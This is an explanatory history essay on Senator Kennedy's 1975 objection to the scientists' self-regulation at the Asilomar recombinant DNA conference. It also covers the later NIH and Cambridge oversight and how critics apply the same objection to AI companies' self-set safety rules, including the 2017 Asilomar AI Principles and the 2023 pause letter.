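# Senator Kennedy's 1975 objection to scientists regulating themselves, and its use against AI companies

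## What did the scientists decide at Asilomar, and what did Kennedy object to?

In February 1975 about 150 people, nearly all of them molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in Pacific Grove, California, and agreed on safety conditions for a new kind of genetic experiment. Scientists had voluntarily halted some of those experiments the previous summer. Edward Kennedy, the Massachusetts Democrat who chaired the Senate's Subcommittee on Health, objected that the scientists had settled a question of public policy without involving the public. He was objecting to self-regulation, in which people or companies write, apply and change the rules that govern them. Critics now make the same objection to AI companies that set their own safety rules.

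American scientists in 1975 were used to governing themselves. The federal government had paid for a vast expansion of research after 1945 on the understanding that scientists "could be trusted to govern their own affairs", according to *The Regulatory Environment for Science* (1986), a review by the Office of Technology Assessment for Congress. Scientists also decided which of their colleagues' proposals deserved the money. At Asilomar they went on to decide how much risk people outside the laboratory should bear, a question that scientific self-government had not been designed to settle.

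### Recombinant DNA and the moratorium

Recombinant DNA is DNA made by joining pieces from different organisms. Natural barriers normally stop unrelated organisms from exchanging genes, as Stanley Cohen of Stanford University explained in *The Manipulation of Genes*, a magazine article of July 1975. Cohen was one of the people who had found a way around them. The method relies on restriction enzymes, proteins that cut DNA at particular points. One of these, EcoRI, leaves "sticky" ends that attach to any other DNA cut with the same enzyme. A researcher can therefore cut open a plasmid (a small ring of DNA that bacteria carry), attach a foreign gene, and put the ring into a bacterium, which then copies the foreign gene along with its own.

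The worry arose because the usual bacterium was *Escherichia coli*, some strains of which live in the human gut. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning to join bacterial genes to SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. At a summer course that year, Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Berg's laboratory, described a plan to put genes from the virus into *E. coli*. Her disclosure caused the alarm that eventually stopped the experiment, according to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist who was teaching at the course, telephoned Berg to object. Berg consulted other scientists and put the work off.

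Nobody knew whether the danger was real. Several million people had already received polio vaccine contaminated with SV40, and the evidence available in 1973 showed no change in their cancer rates, though scientists accepted that a fuller search was needed. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) describes the hazards that one panel of scientists later identified: a transplanted gene might make a bacterium produce a poison, become more virulent, or live in new places, or the foreign DNA might get into a plant or animal and change it. Testing for these hazards would have required the same experiments that people feared.

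In June 1973 scientists at a research meeting in New Hampshire heard that the joining technique worked. They voted to send the National Academy of Sciences a letter asking it to look into the risks, and agreed to publish the letter. The Academy asked Berg to lead the inquiry. *Doomsday*, Time's 1977 report on the controversy, said the Academy had "bounced the problem right back to the molecular biologists". Berg picked six colleagues, who met for one day at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in April 1974.

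Their report, released on 18 July 1974, had no legal force. It asked scientists around the world to join a voluntary moratorium on two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to produce toxins, and joining DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids or to other viral DNA. It also asked researchers to "carefully weigh" experiments linking animal DNA to plasmids or to viruses that infect bacteria. The group asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of biomedical research, to set up an advisory committee and write guidelines, and proposed an international meeting early in 1975.

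### Participants and agenda

Berg drew up the final invitation list for that meeting. About 90 of the invited participants were American, and about 60 came from twelve other countries. In keeping with the July report's promise of a meeting of "involved scientists", nobody attended as the representative of an organisation.

The exceptions were a few lawyers. One of the four non-scientists there recalled the event in the Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015). By this account, their job was to make the scientists aware of "how severe societal sanctions would be" if a dangerous organism escaped. They were there to warn the scientists about the consequences they might face, rather than to represent the public.

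Sixteen journalists also attended, among them reporters from the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal*. All had agreed to file nothing until the conference ended. They could record the sessions to prepare their stories but could not broadcast the tapes. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* (Brandt 2025) describes the discussions as taking place "largely behind closed doors", which is fair as long as the journalists' presence is acknowledged. The public could learn afterwards, in some detail, what the scientists had said, but could not respond before the decision was made.

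The organisers had also narrowed the subject. Brandt traces a much older public argument about the "new biology", which had centred on cloning people and altering human heredity. In 1971 James Watson, who had worked out the structure of DNA with Francis Crick, told a congressional panel that human cloning was too important to leave "solely in the hands of the scientific and medical communities". The same year Leon Kass, a bioethicist then at the National Academy of Sciences, argued for political control of the new biomedical techniques. He thought the open questions were what kind of control to have and who should exercise it.

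The scientists at Asilomar discussed little of this. Shortly before the conference, Kenneth Quade, a member of the public from Pembine, Wisconsin, wrote to ask Berg whether laboratories might soon produce human life by cloning or in artificial wombs. Berg replied by hand that such matters were "not the subject of the conference". There was a reasonable case for leaving them out. Many molecular biologists saw work on simple organisms as quite separate from genetic research on humans, and a meeting of three and a half days could hardly have settled the future of human reproduction. But it meant that the organisers reduced the public's worries to a single question of their own choosing, on which they were the experts.

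The agenda also left out biological weapons. *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*, an article about people absent from the meeting, calls the possible use of recombinant DNA in such weapons one of its most significant and least studied aspects. Matthew Meselson, a molecular biologist known for campaigning against biological weapons, was among the absent. Because the conference was about laboratory accidents, participants did not have to consider how a government might deliberately use the technique.

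### Containment and the vote

David Baltimore, one of the organisers, opened the meeting on Monday 24 February by telling participants that the hazards mattered more than the benefits. He said the organisers would present a statement on the last morning, and that if the audience could not reach consensus, there was nobody else to turn to. Technical talks took up most of the next three days.

The agreement relied on two kinds of containment. Physical containment uses equipment, building design and working practices to keep organisms inside the laboratory. The strictest precautions required specialised facilities, which were then scarce. Biological containment means weakening the organism itself. Time explained that scientists would breed strains of *E. coli* so disabled that they would die almost at once outside their special broth. Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, England,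 led a session on this idea on Tuesday afternoon. A group of researchers stayed up that night to design a safer virus for carrying genes, and by morning they had a design on paper. Most of the safe organisms that parts of the agreement would depend on still had to be made.

Three panels reported on different classes of experiment and disagreed on how strict to be. The plasmid panel proposed an elaborate classification scheme. Joshua Lederberg, a Stanford geneticist, feared that its recommendations would end up "crystallizing into legislation". Ephraim Anderson, a British specialist in intestinal infections, asked the panel's members to raise their hands if they had handled organisms that cause epidemics. They sheepishly admitted that they probably had too little experience. This was awkward because the meeting's authority came from expertise, and many molecular biologists had only rudimentary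 training in handling dangerous germs.

The virus panel thought most work could go ahead under the National Cancer Institute's existing rules for moderate-risk tumour viruses. Andrew Lewis, an NIH virologist, was the only dissenter and wanted such experiments to wait for safer carriers. A day later the panel endorsed both forms of containment for experiments that put viral or animal genes into bacteria. The third panel, on DNA from animals and other organisms whose cells have a nucleus, sorted experiments into three main levels of hazard and attached containment conditions to each, which Fredrickson calls arbitrary. It put "shotgun" experiments, in which a researcher inserts random pieces of an organism's whole genetic material, in the highest level.

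On Wednesday morning participants received an open letter from Science for the People, a grass-roots group that scrutinised science. Its signers wrote that decisions on the research "must not be made without public participation". They did not believe molecular biologists were "capable of wisely regulating this development alone", and they wanted the moratorium to continue until measures to widen public input were in place. The signers were themselves bacterial geneticists and molecular biologists, among them Jonathan Beckwith, whose team had been the first to isolate a gene. The conference held no formal discussion of the letter, and scientific talks took up the rest of the morning.

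The lawyers made a similar point that evening, and they did get a hearing. Daniel Singer, who had selected the panel and was married to Maxine Singer, one of the organisers, told the scientists that the public was paying for the research and would have to have its say. Alexander Capron, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, said that "the public" in practice meant government and the law. Roger Dworkin, of Indiana University, described the ways an injured person might sue and suggested that the secretary of labor might have the final word on laboratory rules. The warning that others would insist on taking part gave the scientists a reason to settle the matter first. By Fredrickson's account, they "stiffened their resolve to close ranks" to show the world that they could finish what they had begun.

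The organisers spent that night writing a provisional statement, and each participant had a copy when the last session began at 8:30 on Thursday morning, with a noon deadline. Someone asked whether there would be a vote on each paragraph, and Berg, who was chairing, said he would prefer something more informal. Brenner then pressed for a show of hands on a single proposition: "Work should proceed, but with appropriate safeguards; the pause is over." It passed overwhelmingly. Berg went through the other sections, taking polls where they seemed useful. Participants tried to amend the definitions of hazard from the floor, and one complained that his working group's statement had "been prostituted".

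As the lunch bell rang, Berg asked who was in favour of adopting the whole statement provisionally. Cohen protested that he could not support something without seeing its wording, which had changed during the morning. Four or five people voted against it, including Watson, Lederberg and Cohen. Waclaw Szybalski and Philippe Kourilsky later said that they had also voted against it.

Two days before these votes, Watson had called for an end to the moratorium without the plasmid panel's restrictions. Lederberg said he feared legislation. Their objections were therefore different from the one Kennedy would make, and the votes should not be read as support for his position. Kourilsky, a French biologist, came closer to it when he later regretted the absence of "ecologists with a global point of view", but he was still asking for more kinds of expert.

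The scientists agreed that most experiments could resume under precautions matched to their supposed risk, and that some should still not go ahead. The Congressional Research Service (1982) accurately described the basis for the precautions as "perceived hypothetical risk", since nobody had more than informed guesses at the time.

### How the agreement became federal policy

The next day, 28 February, the new advisory committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) met for the first time and adopted the provisional statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories in the United States. NIH had established the committee in October 1974 to advise its director and the health department above it, according to NIH testimony.

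Berg's group had asked for a federal committee, and the committee's first act was to adopt what Berg's conference had decided. This is the strongest evidence for calling the Asilomar agreement public policy. NIH was also the conference's main funder. The committee's decision turned what would have been a voluntary professional code, drafted by scientists overnight and amended in a morning, into the government's rule for taxpayer-funded research.

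In the scientists' defense, the rules were interim. The committee was to write proper guidelines later, and the scientists themselves had proposed that a government body do so. Harold Green, a Washington lawyer who addressed the conference on its first day, had told them that government would eventually determine the policy. On this view, Asilomar filled a gap for a few months, when the alternatives were an indefinite pause or no rules.

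Berg, Baltimore and colleagues presented their final *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference* to the National Academy of Sciences with a covering letter dated 29 April. The journal *Science* published a summary, *Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA molecules* (1975), on 6 June. By then, the provisional agreement had governed federally funded work for more than three months. The report was also hard for people outside the profession to follow. Philip Handler, the Academy's president, observed that it was written "only to the cognoscenti in the field".

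### Kennedy's hearing and the objection

Newspapers had paid little attention to recombinant DNA before the conference. Afterwards they ran what Time called "scare headlines", and two months later Kennedy held his first hearings on the new genetics. The catalogue entry for the Senate Labor and Public Welfare Committee's *Genetic engineering 1975* (1975) lists one day of hearings before the Subcommittee on Health, on 22 April 1975, and a 35-page printed record.

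The official subject of the first hearing was an "examination of relationship of free society and its scientific community", which is much broader than laboratory safety. *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*, a hostile account published in Reason later in the decade, said Kennedy held hearings on "possible federal regulations" from April 1975 and counted him among those who had "sniffed an issue". Kennedy did become concerned with regulation and later introduced a bill on it, but the first hearing was formally about a prior question, where scientists stood in relation to everyone else.

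The line most often attributed to Kennedy is that the scientists at Asilomar were making public policy in private. It is uncertain whether he said this at the hearing on 22 April, as writers sometimes claim, so the remark is better treated as a short statement of his position in 1975.

Kennedy's objection contains two claims. The claim that the scientists were making public policy is well founded, given what the NIH committee did on 28 February. The claim that they were doing so in private needs qualifying. The scientists had published their concerns in 1973 and 1974, they let reporters sit through the whole conference, and they kept tapes for an archive. But the decision was private in the sense that nobody outside the invited group had a vote, and the one document that asked for wider participation got no formal discussion.

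Kennedy's objection was that molecular biologists had no authority to impose the containment rules on behalf of the public. Someone could agree with him and still think the scientists had judged the danger correctly, or even that their rules were too strict. The scientists' best reply was that they alone understood the experiments, and had shown good faith by restricting their own work at some personal sacrifice. One scientist, quoted by the Genetic Literacy Project, praised their "self denial and social responsibility".

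That reply works better for the moratorium than for the conference. Researchers who stop their own experiments impose no new risk on anyone, so they hardly need permission. But at the conference in February 1975, the scientists were deciding to start again. They knew the techniques far better than any senator did, so they could better judge how likely an organism was to escape. That expertise didn't qualify them to decide how much of that risk a town should accept in return for new knowledge. They also had a stake in that decision, because the restrictions fell on their own research.

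Kennedy's objection, as recorded, is less clear about what should have happened instead. Science for the People wanted the pause to last until the public had a way to take part. Capron expected agencies and legislators to speak for the public. Kennedy's remark fits either position, and it could support anything from a duty to consult the public to a binding public say over which experiments could go ahead.

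## Does Kennedy's argument hold, judged by what happened next?

In his 1975 remark, Kennedy stated a conclusion without the argument for it, which runs as follows. Restarting the experiments exposed people outside the laboratory to whatever danger there was. How much danger is worth accepting in return for new knowledge is a question of values, which no experiment can answer, and training in molecular biology gives nobody special authority on such questions. So the public, or people answerable to it, should have shared in the decision.

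Kennedy said most of this himself two years later. When he introduced a bill on 1 April 1977, he told the Senate that balancing risk against benefit lay in "the public domain", and that public processes therefore had to settle it. Norman Latker, the health department's patent counsel, forwarded the speech to universities in *Letter from Norman J. Latker to Holders of HEW Institutional Patent Agreements*.

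The 1975 remark also combined two complaints that call for different remedies. One was that the scientists decided in secret, and the other was that they were the wrong people to decide. Opening the meeting and publishing the papers could have fixed the secrecy, but the same 150 people would still have made the decisions. Journalists attended Asilomar, which partly answers the complaint about secrecy but not the one about who decided.

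A defender of the scientists can dispute every step of Kennedy's argument, starting with the claim that outsiders faced a risk. Nobody had shown that they did, but the scientists had stopped work because they could not rule it out, and people living nearby would still bear a risk that nobody had measured.

The point that only experts could assess the hazard is harder to answer, because estimating a hazard is hard to separate from choosing how much of it to accept. A biologist who assigns an experiment to the strictest laboratories is doing both at once. Kennedy's argument still holds, because he wanted the public to share in the decision and did not expect senators to do the biology. But the decision can't be neatly divided so that experts supply the facts and everyone else then supplies the values.

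Societies also let experts make value judgments all the time. Surgeons decide when an operation is too dangerous, and engineers decide how strong a bridge should be. But they work under licences, codes and laws that elected bodies can rewrite, and the biologists at Asilomar had no comparable mandate.

The scientists disclosed a possible danger and voluntarily paused their work. If doing so costs scientists control of their field, the next group may keep quiet, which is a difficulty for Kennedy's argument. In the summer of 1977, Sullivan, the science editor of the New York Times, reported in *Legislating the Laboratories* that the people who first sounded the alarm almost wished they had not.

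Two more defences depend on later events. One is that the rules were provisional and went to a public agency. The other is that frightened laypeople would have blocked useful research.

### The NIH's public review

The NIH's advisory committee spent 1975 turning the interim rules into full guidelines. Donald Fredrickson, the agency's director, later described the process to Kennedy's subcommittee in *Summary Statement* (Fredrickson, 1977). He said the advisory committee recommended a draft in December 1975 after several open meetings. In February 1976 he put the draft before a different advisory committee, whose members came from law, ethics and consumer affairs as well as science, and heard public witnesses. He issued the guidelines on 23 June 1976. They prohibited some experiments, set conditions for others, and were in several respects stricter than the Asilomar terms.

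Fredrickson also published the letters he had received and a transcript of the public hearing. At a National Academy of Sciences forum in March 1977, Francine Simring of the environmental group Friends of the Earth congratulated him on this (discussion printed with Fredrickson's *An Overview of the Role of NIH and Other Federal Agencies*, 1977). She added that the volume held "some" of the correspondence, although he had said it held all of it.

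Other critics gave the agency less credit. Park and Thacher (1977), in *Dealing With Experts*, an article in the magazine of Science for the People, complained of "minimal public participation". They noted that most of the scientists who drafted the guidelines were already using the technique or planning to. Both accounts are fair. Outsiders could read and criticise the draft and see the criticism in print, which largely answers the complaint about secrecy. But they became involved after scientists had written the draft, and they could only advise.

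That was enough to please Kennedy at the time. In a letter to Fredrickson dated 22 July (Kennedy, 1976), he praised a "thorough and statesmanlike job" and singled out the involvement of knowledgeable people from outside science. It seems that in 1976 he would accept consultation, with a public official making the final decision. He was now worried about coverage, because the guidelines applied only to research that the NIH funded, and a company spending its own money could ignore them. Also on 22 July, he and Senator Jacob Javits wrote to the President about extending the rules to other federal agencies and private industry.

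### The Cambridge review board

On the day Fredrickson issued the guidelines, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, was debating whether to ban the research altogether. Harvard wanted to build a laboratory at P3, the second strictest of the guidelines' four levels of physical containment. In February it had advertised a public meeting in the classified pages of a local newspaper. According to *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025), a history of the city's rules, the notice mentioned renovation and research on "animal cells, tumors, viruses, and plasmids" but not recombinant DNA. Few people came. Scientists who opposed the laboratory then invited a city councillor, Barbara Ackermann, to observe Harvard's internal review, and in June a local weekly put "Biohazards at Harvard" on its cover.

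Alfred Vellucci, the mayor, had been picking fights with Harvard for years. At the hearings he asked whether the work would be safer in a maximum-security laboratory in an unpopulated place than in one of the most crowded cities in the country. He asked the dean of Harvard's School of Public Health, who lived in Brookline, how he would feel if the work were being done there. The dean admitted he would sympathise. These were questions about who should bear a risk, and a layman could ask them as well as anyone.

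At the second hearing, on 7 July, the council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. It also voted to set up a review board.

In a letter to the council (City of Cambridge, 1976), the city manager explained how he had chosen the board's members. He had rejected a mixture of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens because he thought the two camps would spend their time trying to win over the neutrals. He had also rejected a panel of scientists, because the issue had reached the city through scientists' disagreements and he doubted that he could find knowledgeable ones without fixed views. So he picked residents from different parts of the city, including a structural engineer, a former mayor who ran a business, a former councillor, a nurse who was also a social worker, a nun who worked for a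 hospital, and a physician certified in infectious diseases. Another member, Sheldon Krimsky, taught at Tufts University and had ties to Science for the People. The city's health commissioner chaired the board at first, but gave up his vote because of a possible conflict of interest.

The Cambridge Experimentation Review Board could hire consultants, demand laboratory plans and question the universities' own safety committees. It heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours, by the count in The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*. The witnesses ranged from NIH officials to laboratory technicians. In January 1977 the board unanimously recommended that P3 research go ahead under the NIH guidelines, with some additions:

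- P3 experiments had to use a bacterial strain at least as enfeebled as the grade called EK-2, which rarely survives outside a laboratory.
- Universities had to strengthen their safety committees and check whether organisms were escaping.
- A new city committee would oversee all the research.

The board also urged the federal government to extend the guidelines to industry and to keep a register of laboratory workers so that researchers could detect illnesses that took years to appear.

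Dalton reports in *DNA, Eventually* that scientists on opposite sides praised the board's work. George Wald, who opposed the research, admired the board's "sober judgement". Matthew Meselson, who supported it, had one reservation. He thought the combination of P3 laboratories and EK-2 bacteria would be safe enough for P4 experiments. The board's chairman replied that it added a precaution "at not much trouble to the researcher". The board had taken the idea from a University of Michigan study.

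On 7 February 1977 Vellucci proposed a complete ban and lost. Dalton's *City Council Approves DNA Research* reports that the council then adopted the board's recommendations unanimously. The city's ordinance prohibited P4 work and required safety training for laboratory staff. It also required technicians on the universities' safety committees, which went beyond the federal guidelines, according to the National Library of Medicine.

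So the fear that laypeople would block useful research was partly justified. The council halted the work for about seven months, though four of its nine members voted against the halt. David Baltimore, one of the Asilomar organisers, complained to his university that the Cambridge ordinance forbade work that the NIH allowed. In New York, the legislature passed a restrictive bill, which the governor vetoed in 1977 after biologists lobbied him, according to Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech’s 1st “Asilomar Moment”*. But in Cambridge, the citizens who had time to study the question rejected both a ban and simply trusting the universities.

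Krimsky called the board a "singularly important counter-example" to the belief that citizens cannot follow a complex technical debate. He was judging his own work, but the praise from Wald and Meselson supports him. Still, the case supports a narrower conclusion than people often draw from it, including writers who now offer it as a model for AI. The board included a physician, a nurse and an engineer, so it was not a random sample of the public. Its members also had months to learn and heard from scientists who disagreed with one another. Park and Thacher, who admired the board, thought those conditions were essential but rarely achievable.

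The board's task was also narrow. The city asked whether P3 research might harm public health, and the members left the wider ethical questions alone. They therefore spent most of their time on the technical part of the problem, where laypeople would be expected to be weakest, and did well. They had less chance to show how citizens would weigh a serious risk against a large benefit, but they did say that citizens should decide. They wrote that the pursuit of knowledge could not justify exposing the public to risks "unless an informed citizenry is willing to accept those risks".

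### Did participation help the biotechnology industry?

Greater Boston now has the densest concentration of biotechnology companies in the world, and Cambridge is at its centre. Scheffler argues that local rules helped. When Biogen was looking for an American laboratory in 1980, one of its executives preferred Cambridge because the fight there was over, while neighbouring towns were still unpredictable. Later, lenders and landlords asked the city for proof that a company had been through the city's approval process. By 2024 about ninety communities in the area had passed rules of their own.

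This is good evidence that an industry can grow quickly under strict rules, but it doesn't prove that public participation caused the growth. Biogen's American advisers wanted to be near Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which would have been in Cambridge whatever the council did. Biotechnology also grew quickly around San Francisco, where companies looked for towns with lenient rules or none.

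Companies valued settled rules, and public participation did not always provide them. In 1981 some 200 residents of neighbouring Somerville met to question another company, the Genetics Institute, about its plans. The city refused a permit and the company went elsewhere. When the industry later wrote a model ordinance for other towns, it gave the power of approval to boards of health rather than public hearings.

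### Kennedy's bill and the fight over local rules

By early 1977 many scientists wanted a federal law, largely to stop more cities from doing what Cambridge had done. Norton Zinder, a biologist at Rockefeller University, told the Academy's forum that he was surprised to be supporting one. He thought a patchwork of local rules would lead to "chaos, confusion, and ultimately to hypocrisy". Fredrickson wanted a law because a federal committee he chaired had found that no existing law, or combination of laws, clearly covered all the research. He did not want the NIH to fill the gap, because he thought an agency that had helped write the standards should not also enforce them.

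On 1 April, Kennedy introduced the Carter administration's bill, S. 1217. It would allow people to make or possess recombinant DNA only in a licensed facility and as part of a registered project. The health secretary would set the standards, starting from the NIH guidelines, and could send inspectors and revoke licences. Employers could not punish workers who took part in proceedings under the law.

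Kennedy thought the bill gave the public too small a role, and by July his committee had rewritten it. The new version moved the power to license and regulate from the health department to an eleven-member commission appointed by the President, on the grounds that the department's own NIH paid for much of the research. Six members had to be people who had never worked professionally in biological research, and the other five could not have a financial interest in recombinant DNA. Kennedy now wanted non-biologists to hold a majority on the body that made the rules, which was much more than the consultation he had praised a year earlier.

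Researchers objected strongly to the bill. Fields reported in *Scientists Fight Senate DNA Bill* that Harlyn Halvorson, a former president of the American Society for Microbiology, complained that it would "delegate too much authority to lay people". At two summer research conferences, 277 scientists signed protests. Some opponents compared the bill to Lysenkoism, the Soviet suppression of genetics under Stalin. Sullivan rejected the comparison because the Soviet government had decreed what was true, whereas Congress was trying to decide what was safe.

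The other dispute was about preemption, the power of a federal law to override state and local ones. The administration's bill would have displaced local rules but let a city seek an exemption for rules at least as strict as the federal ones. Joshua Lederberg, who had voted against the Asilomar statement, heard that Kennedy's committee had weakened even this limited preemption. In a letter to Kennedy dated 8 April (Lederberg, 1977), he warned that if every locality reopened the debate, researchers would never know what the law required of them. As a compromise, he suggested that federal law govern hazards to the whole nation and local law govern any special burden on a particular place.

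Kennedy's principle that the public should decide was sensible but hard to apply to germs, because it did not specify whether the public meant Cambridge or the whole United States. An organism that escaped in Cambridge would endanger the city first and might then endanger everyone. Dahl reports in *Senate DNA Bill Draws Vellucci Ire* that Vellucci feared Congress would "put the cities and towns out of business", although a lawyer for Kennedy's subcommittee said that stricter local rules would survive. Both sides could claim to speak for democratic control.

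Kennedy put off action on the bill in September 1977, and the legislation eventually died in a House committee. Xconomy attributes this partly to animosity between that committee's chairman and the chairman of the subcommittee shaping the bill. In *The Recombinant DNA Act*, Zimmerman (1978), a House staff member, blamed the many amendments about small procedural points and scientists who misunderstood administrative law. He said nobody in the argument had disputed that the NIH guidelines should be the safety standard. A simpler two-year bill to extend them to everyone, which Fredrickson endorsed, did not become law either.

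The defeat is weak evidence against Kennedy's argument, because Congress never rejected the idea that the public should share in the decision. He also got part of what he wanted without a law. In late 1978, after prodding from the health secretary, Fredrickson added people from a wider range of backgrounds to the NIH's advisory committee. The rules were still not compulsory for private companies, though by 1980 firms such as Genentech and Eli Lilly were voluntarily submitting proposals to the committee.

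### The hazards that did not appear

While Congress argued, the case for alarm weakened. In July 1977 Fredrickson received a report on a workshop at Falmouth, Massachusetts, where about 50 participants had agreed unanimously that inserting foreign DNA could not make the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* cause an epidemic. The NIH began to relax its guidelines, and the feared accidents never happened. LeRoy Walters, a bioethicist who served three terms on the advisory committee, wrote in the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that the precautions had probably delayed the research by two or three years at most.

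The safety of the experiments does not prove Kennedy wrong, because his argument was about who may take chances with other people's lives, whether or not anyone is hurt. A driver who speeds through a town takes such a chance even if he hits nobody. In 1975, neither Kennedy nor the scientists knew that the experiments were safe.

The absence of accidents counts against strict rules, because it means they added little safety for the time they took. But this applies equally to the rules scientists wrote at Asilomar and the ones citizens added in Cambridge. Both groups were more cautious than they needed to be, so the outcome is no reason to prefer one to the other.

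## Who has turned the objection against self-regulation in AI?

Most critics who make Kennedy's argument about AI do not mention him. They usually draw on later criticism of Asilomar by lawyers, historians and some of the biologists themselves. The exception is Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London and quoted Kennedy in 2023.

### The anniversary meeting of 2000

Alexander Capron, one of the lawyers who addressed the scientists in 1975, organised a meeting for the conference's 25th anniversary. Many of the original organisers came, along with philosophers, historians, ethicists and government officials, according to Blue and Hogan (2024), in *Getting democracy wrong*. They agreed that the 1975 model no longer worked. Opinion on biotechnology had become too polarised for consensus, and disputes over genetically modified food had shown that promises of containment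 did not settle people's commercial and ethical worries. Biologists also had commercial interests by then, so they were less credible as their own regulators. Krieger (2000), in *Genetic researchers cite specter of profits*, reported that the returning scientists worried about the pressure on firms to earn profits.

Capron later drew a conclusion close to Kennedy's. In a 2015 article excerpted by the Genetic Literacy Project, he recalled a consensus at the anniversary meeting that the 1975 conference had succeeded only because its organisers limited it to safety. Gene editing raised wider questions, and he thought a group dominated by scientists was "too self-interested and unrepresentative" to address them. Policy, he wrote, should come from "a more democratic process". He had already made a similar point at Asilomar, two months before Kennedy's hearing.

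Some people worried about AI meanwhile saw the 1975 Asilomar conference as a model. By 2015 it had already been cited as one in debates on AI and autonomous weapons, according to an editorial republished by the Center for Genetics and Society. Katja Grace wrote a report on the conference for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI.

### The Asilomar AI Principles

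In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit founded in 2014 to reduce large-scale risks from technology, held its own conference at Asilomar. The event page, Conn (2017), *Beneficial AI 2017*, lists about 157 attendees, close to the number who came in 1975. IIIM, an Icelandic research institute whose director attended, counted 150. Blue and Hogan put attendance at over 1,000, which is almost certainly a mistake.

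The Future of Life Institute describes its conferences as "invite-only". Its guests in 2017 included Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, Sam Altman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI, and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI and later a co-founder of Anthropic. Employees of Google and Microsoft sat on the seven-member scientific organising committee, and Elon Musk was a sponsor. People who ran AI companies, or soon would, therefore helped write principles for their own industry. Anthony Romero of the American Civil Liberties Union and Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch also spoke, on a panel about policy. The institute published talks only with the speaker's approval, though it expected to post nearly all of them.

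The drafting was more orderly than in 1975. The Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes how staff collected published views on managing AI, condensed them into a list, and revised it after surveying the attendees. Small groups at the conference then suggested changes and sometimes wrote competing versions of a principle. A final survey measured support for each version, and the institute kept 23 principles, each backed by at least 90% of participants. Although the institute was looking for the shared vision of "the AI community", it surveyed only its conference guests.

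The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) fall into three groups. Five concern research, including one that developers should cooperate to avoid "corner-cutting on safety standards". Thirteen concern ethics and values, such as privacy, shared prosperity and human control. The last five concern the longer term, including that AI systems that can improve or copy themselves should be under "strict safety and control measures", and that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, should serve "widely shared ethical ideals". The principles don't specify who would decide what those ideals are, or what should happen to a company that ignores them.

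The biologists' statement was specific enough for a federal committee to adopt as interim rules, while the AI principles were voluntary and too general for that. Kennedy's charge that the scientists were making public policy therefore fits the 2017 meeting poorly. A fairer charge would be that a private group chose the terms for discussing a public question.

Stilgoe (2023) makes roughly this complaint in *Summit and new UKRI programme can drive a democratic approach to regulation*. He quotes Kennedy as calling the biologists' efforts "commendable" but "inadequate", because the issues "extend far beyond their technical competence". The shorter, familiar version of Kennedy's remark, about making policy in private, omits this reason. Stilgoe considers the 2017 meeting more inclusive than the 1975 one, but calls its principles "weak and speculative" and says they have done little to make AI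 more ethical.

Stilgoe credited AI researchers with raising the alarm, but added that alarm bells "do not tell us what to do next". He wanted governments to hear from the people whose lives and jobs AI would disrupt. He called for "real democracy", but the two means he discussed were a British summit and a £31 million research programme that he was helping to lead. Both could consult the public but not give it a binding vote, and by 1977 Kennedy wanted much more than consultation.

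### Blue and Hogan's critique and the pause letter

Blue and Hogan, two Canadian academics, make a longer case against the 2017 meeting without mentioning Kennedy. Their title echoes the historian Benjamin Hurlbut, whom they cite for the view that the Asilomar model "gets democracy wrong". On this view, the whole public should shape a technology, not only the people who stand to profit from it.

They say the institute used the meeting to set an agenda. They associate it with longtermism, the view that protecting people in the distant future should be a priority now, and argue that talk of superintelligence distracts from present harms such as surveillance and discrimination. They also say the process restricted public engagement and strengthened the industry's control over how governments regulate AI.

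The criticism about the agenda is partly right. The organisers gave a whole day to human-level AI and superintelligence. But they spent much of the first day on jobs and prosperity and the last morning on law, policy and ethics, and only five of the 23 principles are about the longer term. Blue and Hogan also say that the sessions dealt with "ways to circumvent regulation". The programme doesn't support this. The session on law was about how to make legal systems fairer and help them "keep pace with AI". Dan Weld, a signatory and computer scientist at the University of Washington, objected that one principle seemed to imply that superhuman AI was an immediate danger, which he considered a "distraction" from problems such as job loss. The institute published his objection.

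The criticism about participation is sound even though a few critics of the industry were invited, because the public could read the principles but had no part in writing them. Blue and Hogan make the guest list sound narrower than it was. They name Meredith Whittaker among the industry critics who were absent, but the institute lists her in its group photograph. Kate Crawford, whose work they cite on AI's environmental damage, spoke on the panel about law.

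Their claim about industry control is harder to reconcile with what the institute did next. The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (March 2023) asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter listed questions such as whether to build minds that might replace humans, and said such decisions "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". It called on governments to impose the pause if the labs did not act quickly, and it also called for new regulators and legal liability for harm caused by AI.

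This is very close to Kennedy's objection, although the letter does not name him. The letter also came from the organisation that had copied Asilomar. A group trying to keep companies in control would be unlikely to ask governments to stop the industry's most important work. Blue and Hogan nevertheless think the letter was based on the assumption that companies would stay in charge, and one passage supports them. "AI labs and independent experts" were to write the safety protocols during the pause, and outside experts were to check them. Governments could stop the work and regulate it, but the people who knew the technology would still decide what counted as safe.

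The institute gave the public a larger role in its 2025 statement on superintelligence, which more than 134,000 people have signed. The statement, quoted by the Center for AI Safety, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is both scientific consensus that it can be done safely and "strong public buy-in". It does not explain how public buy-in would be measured.

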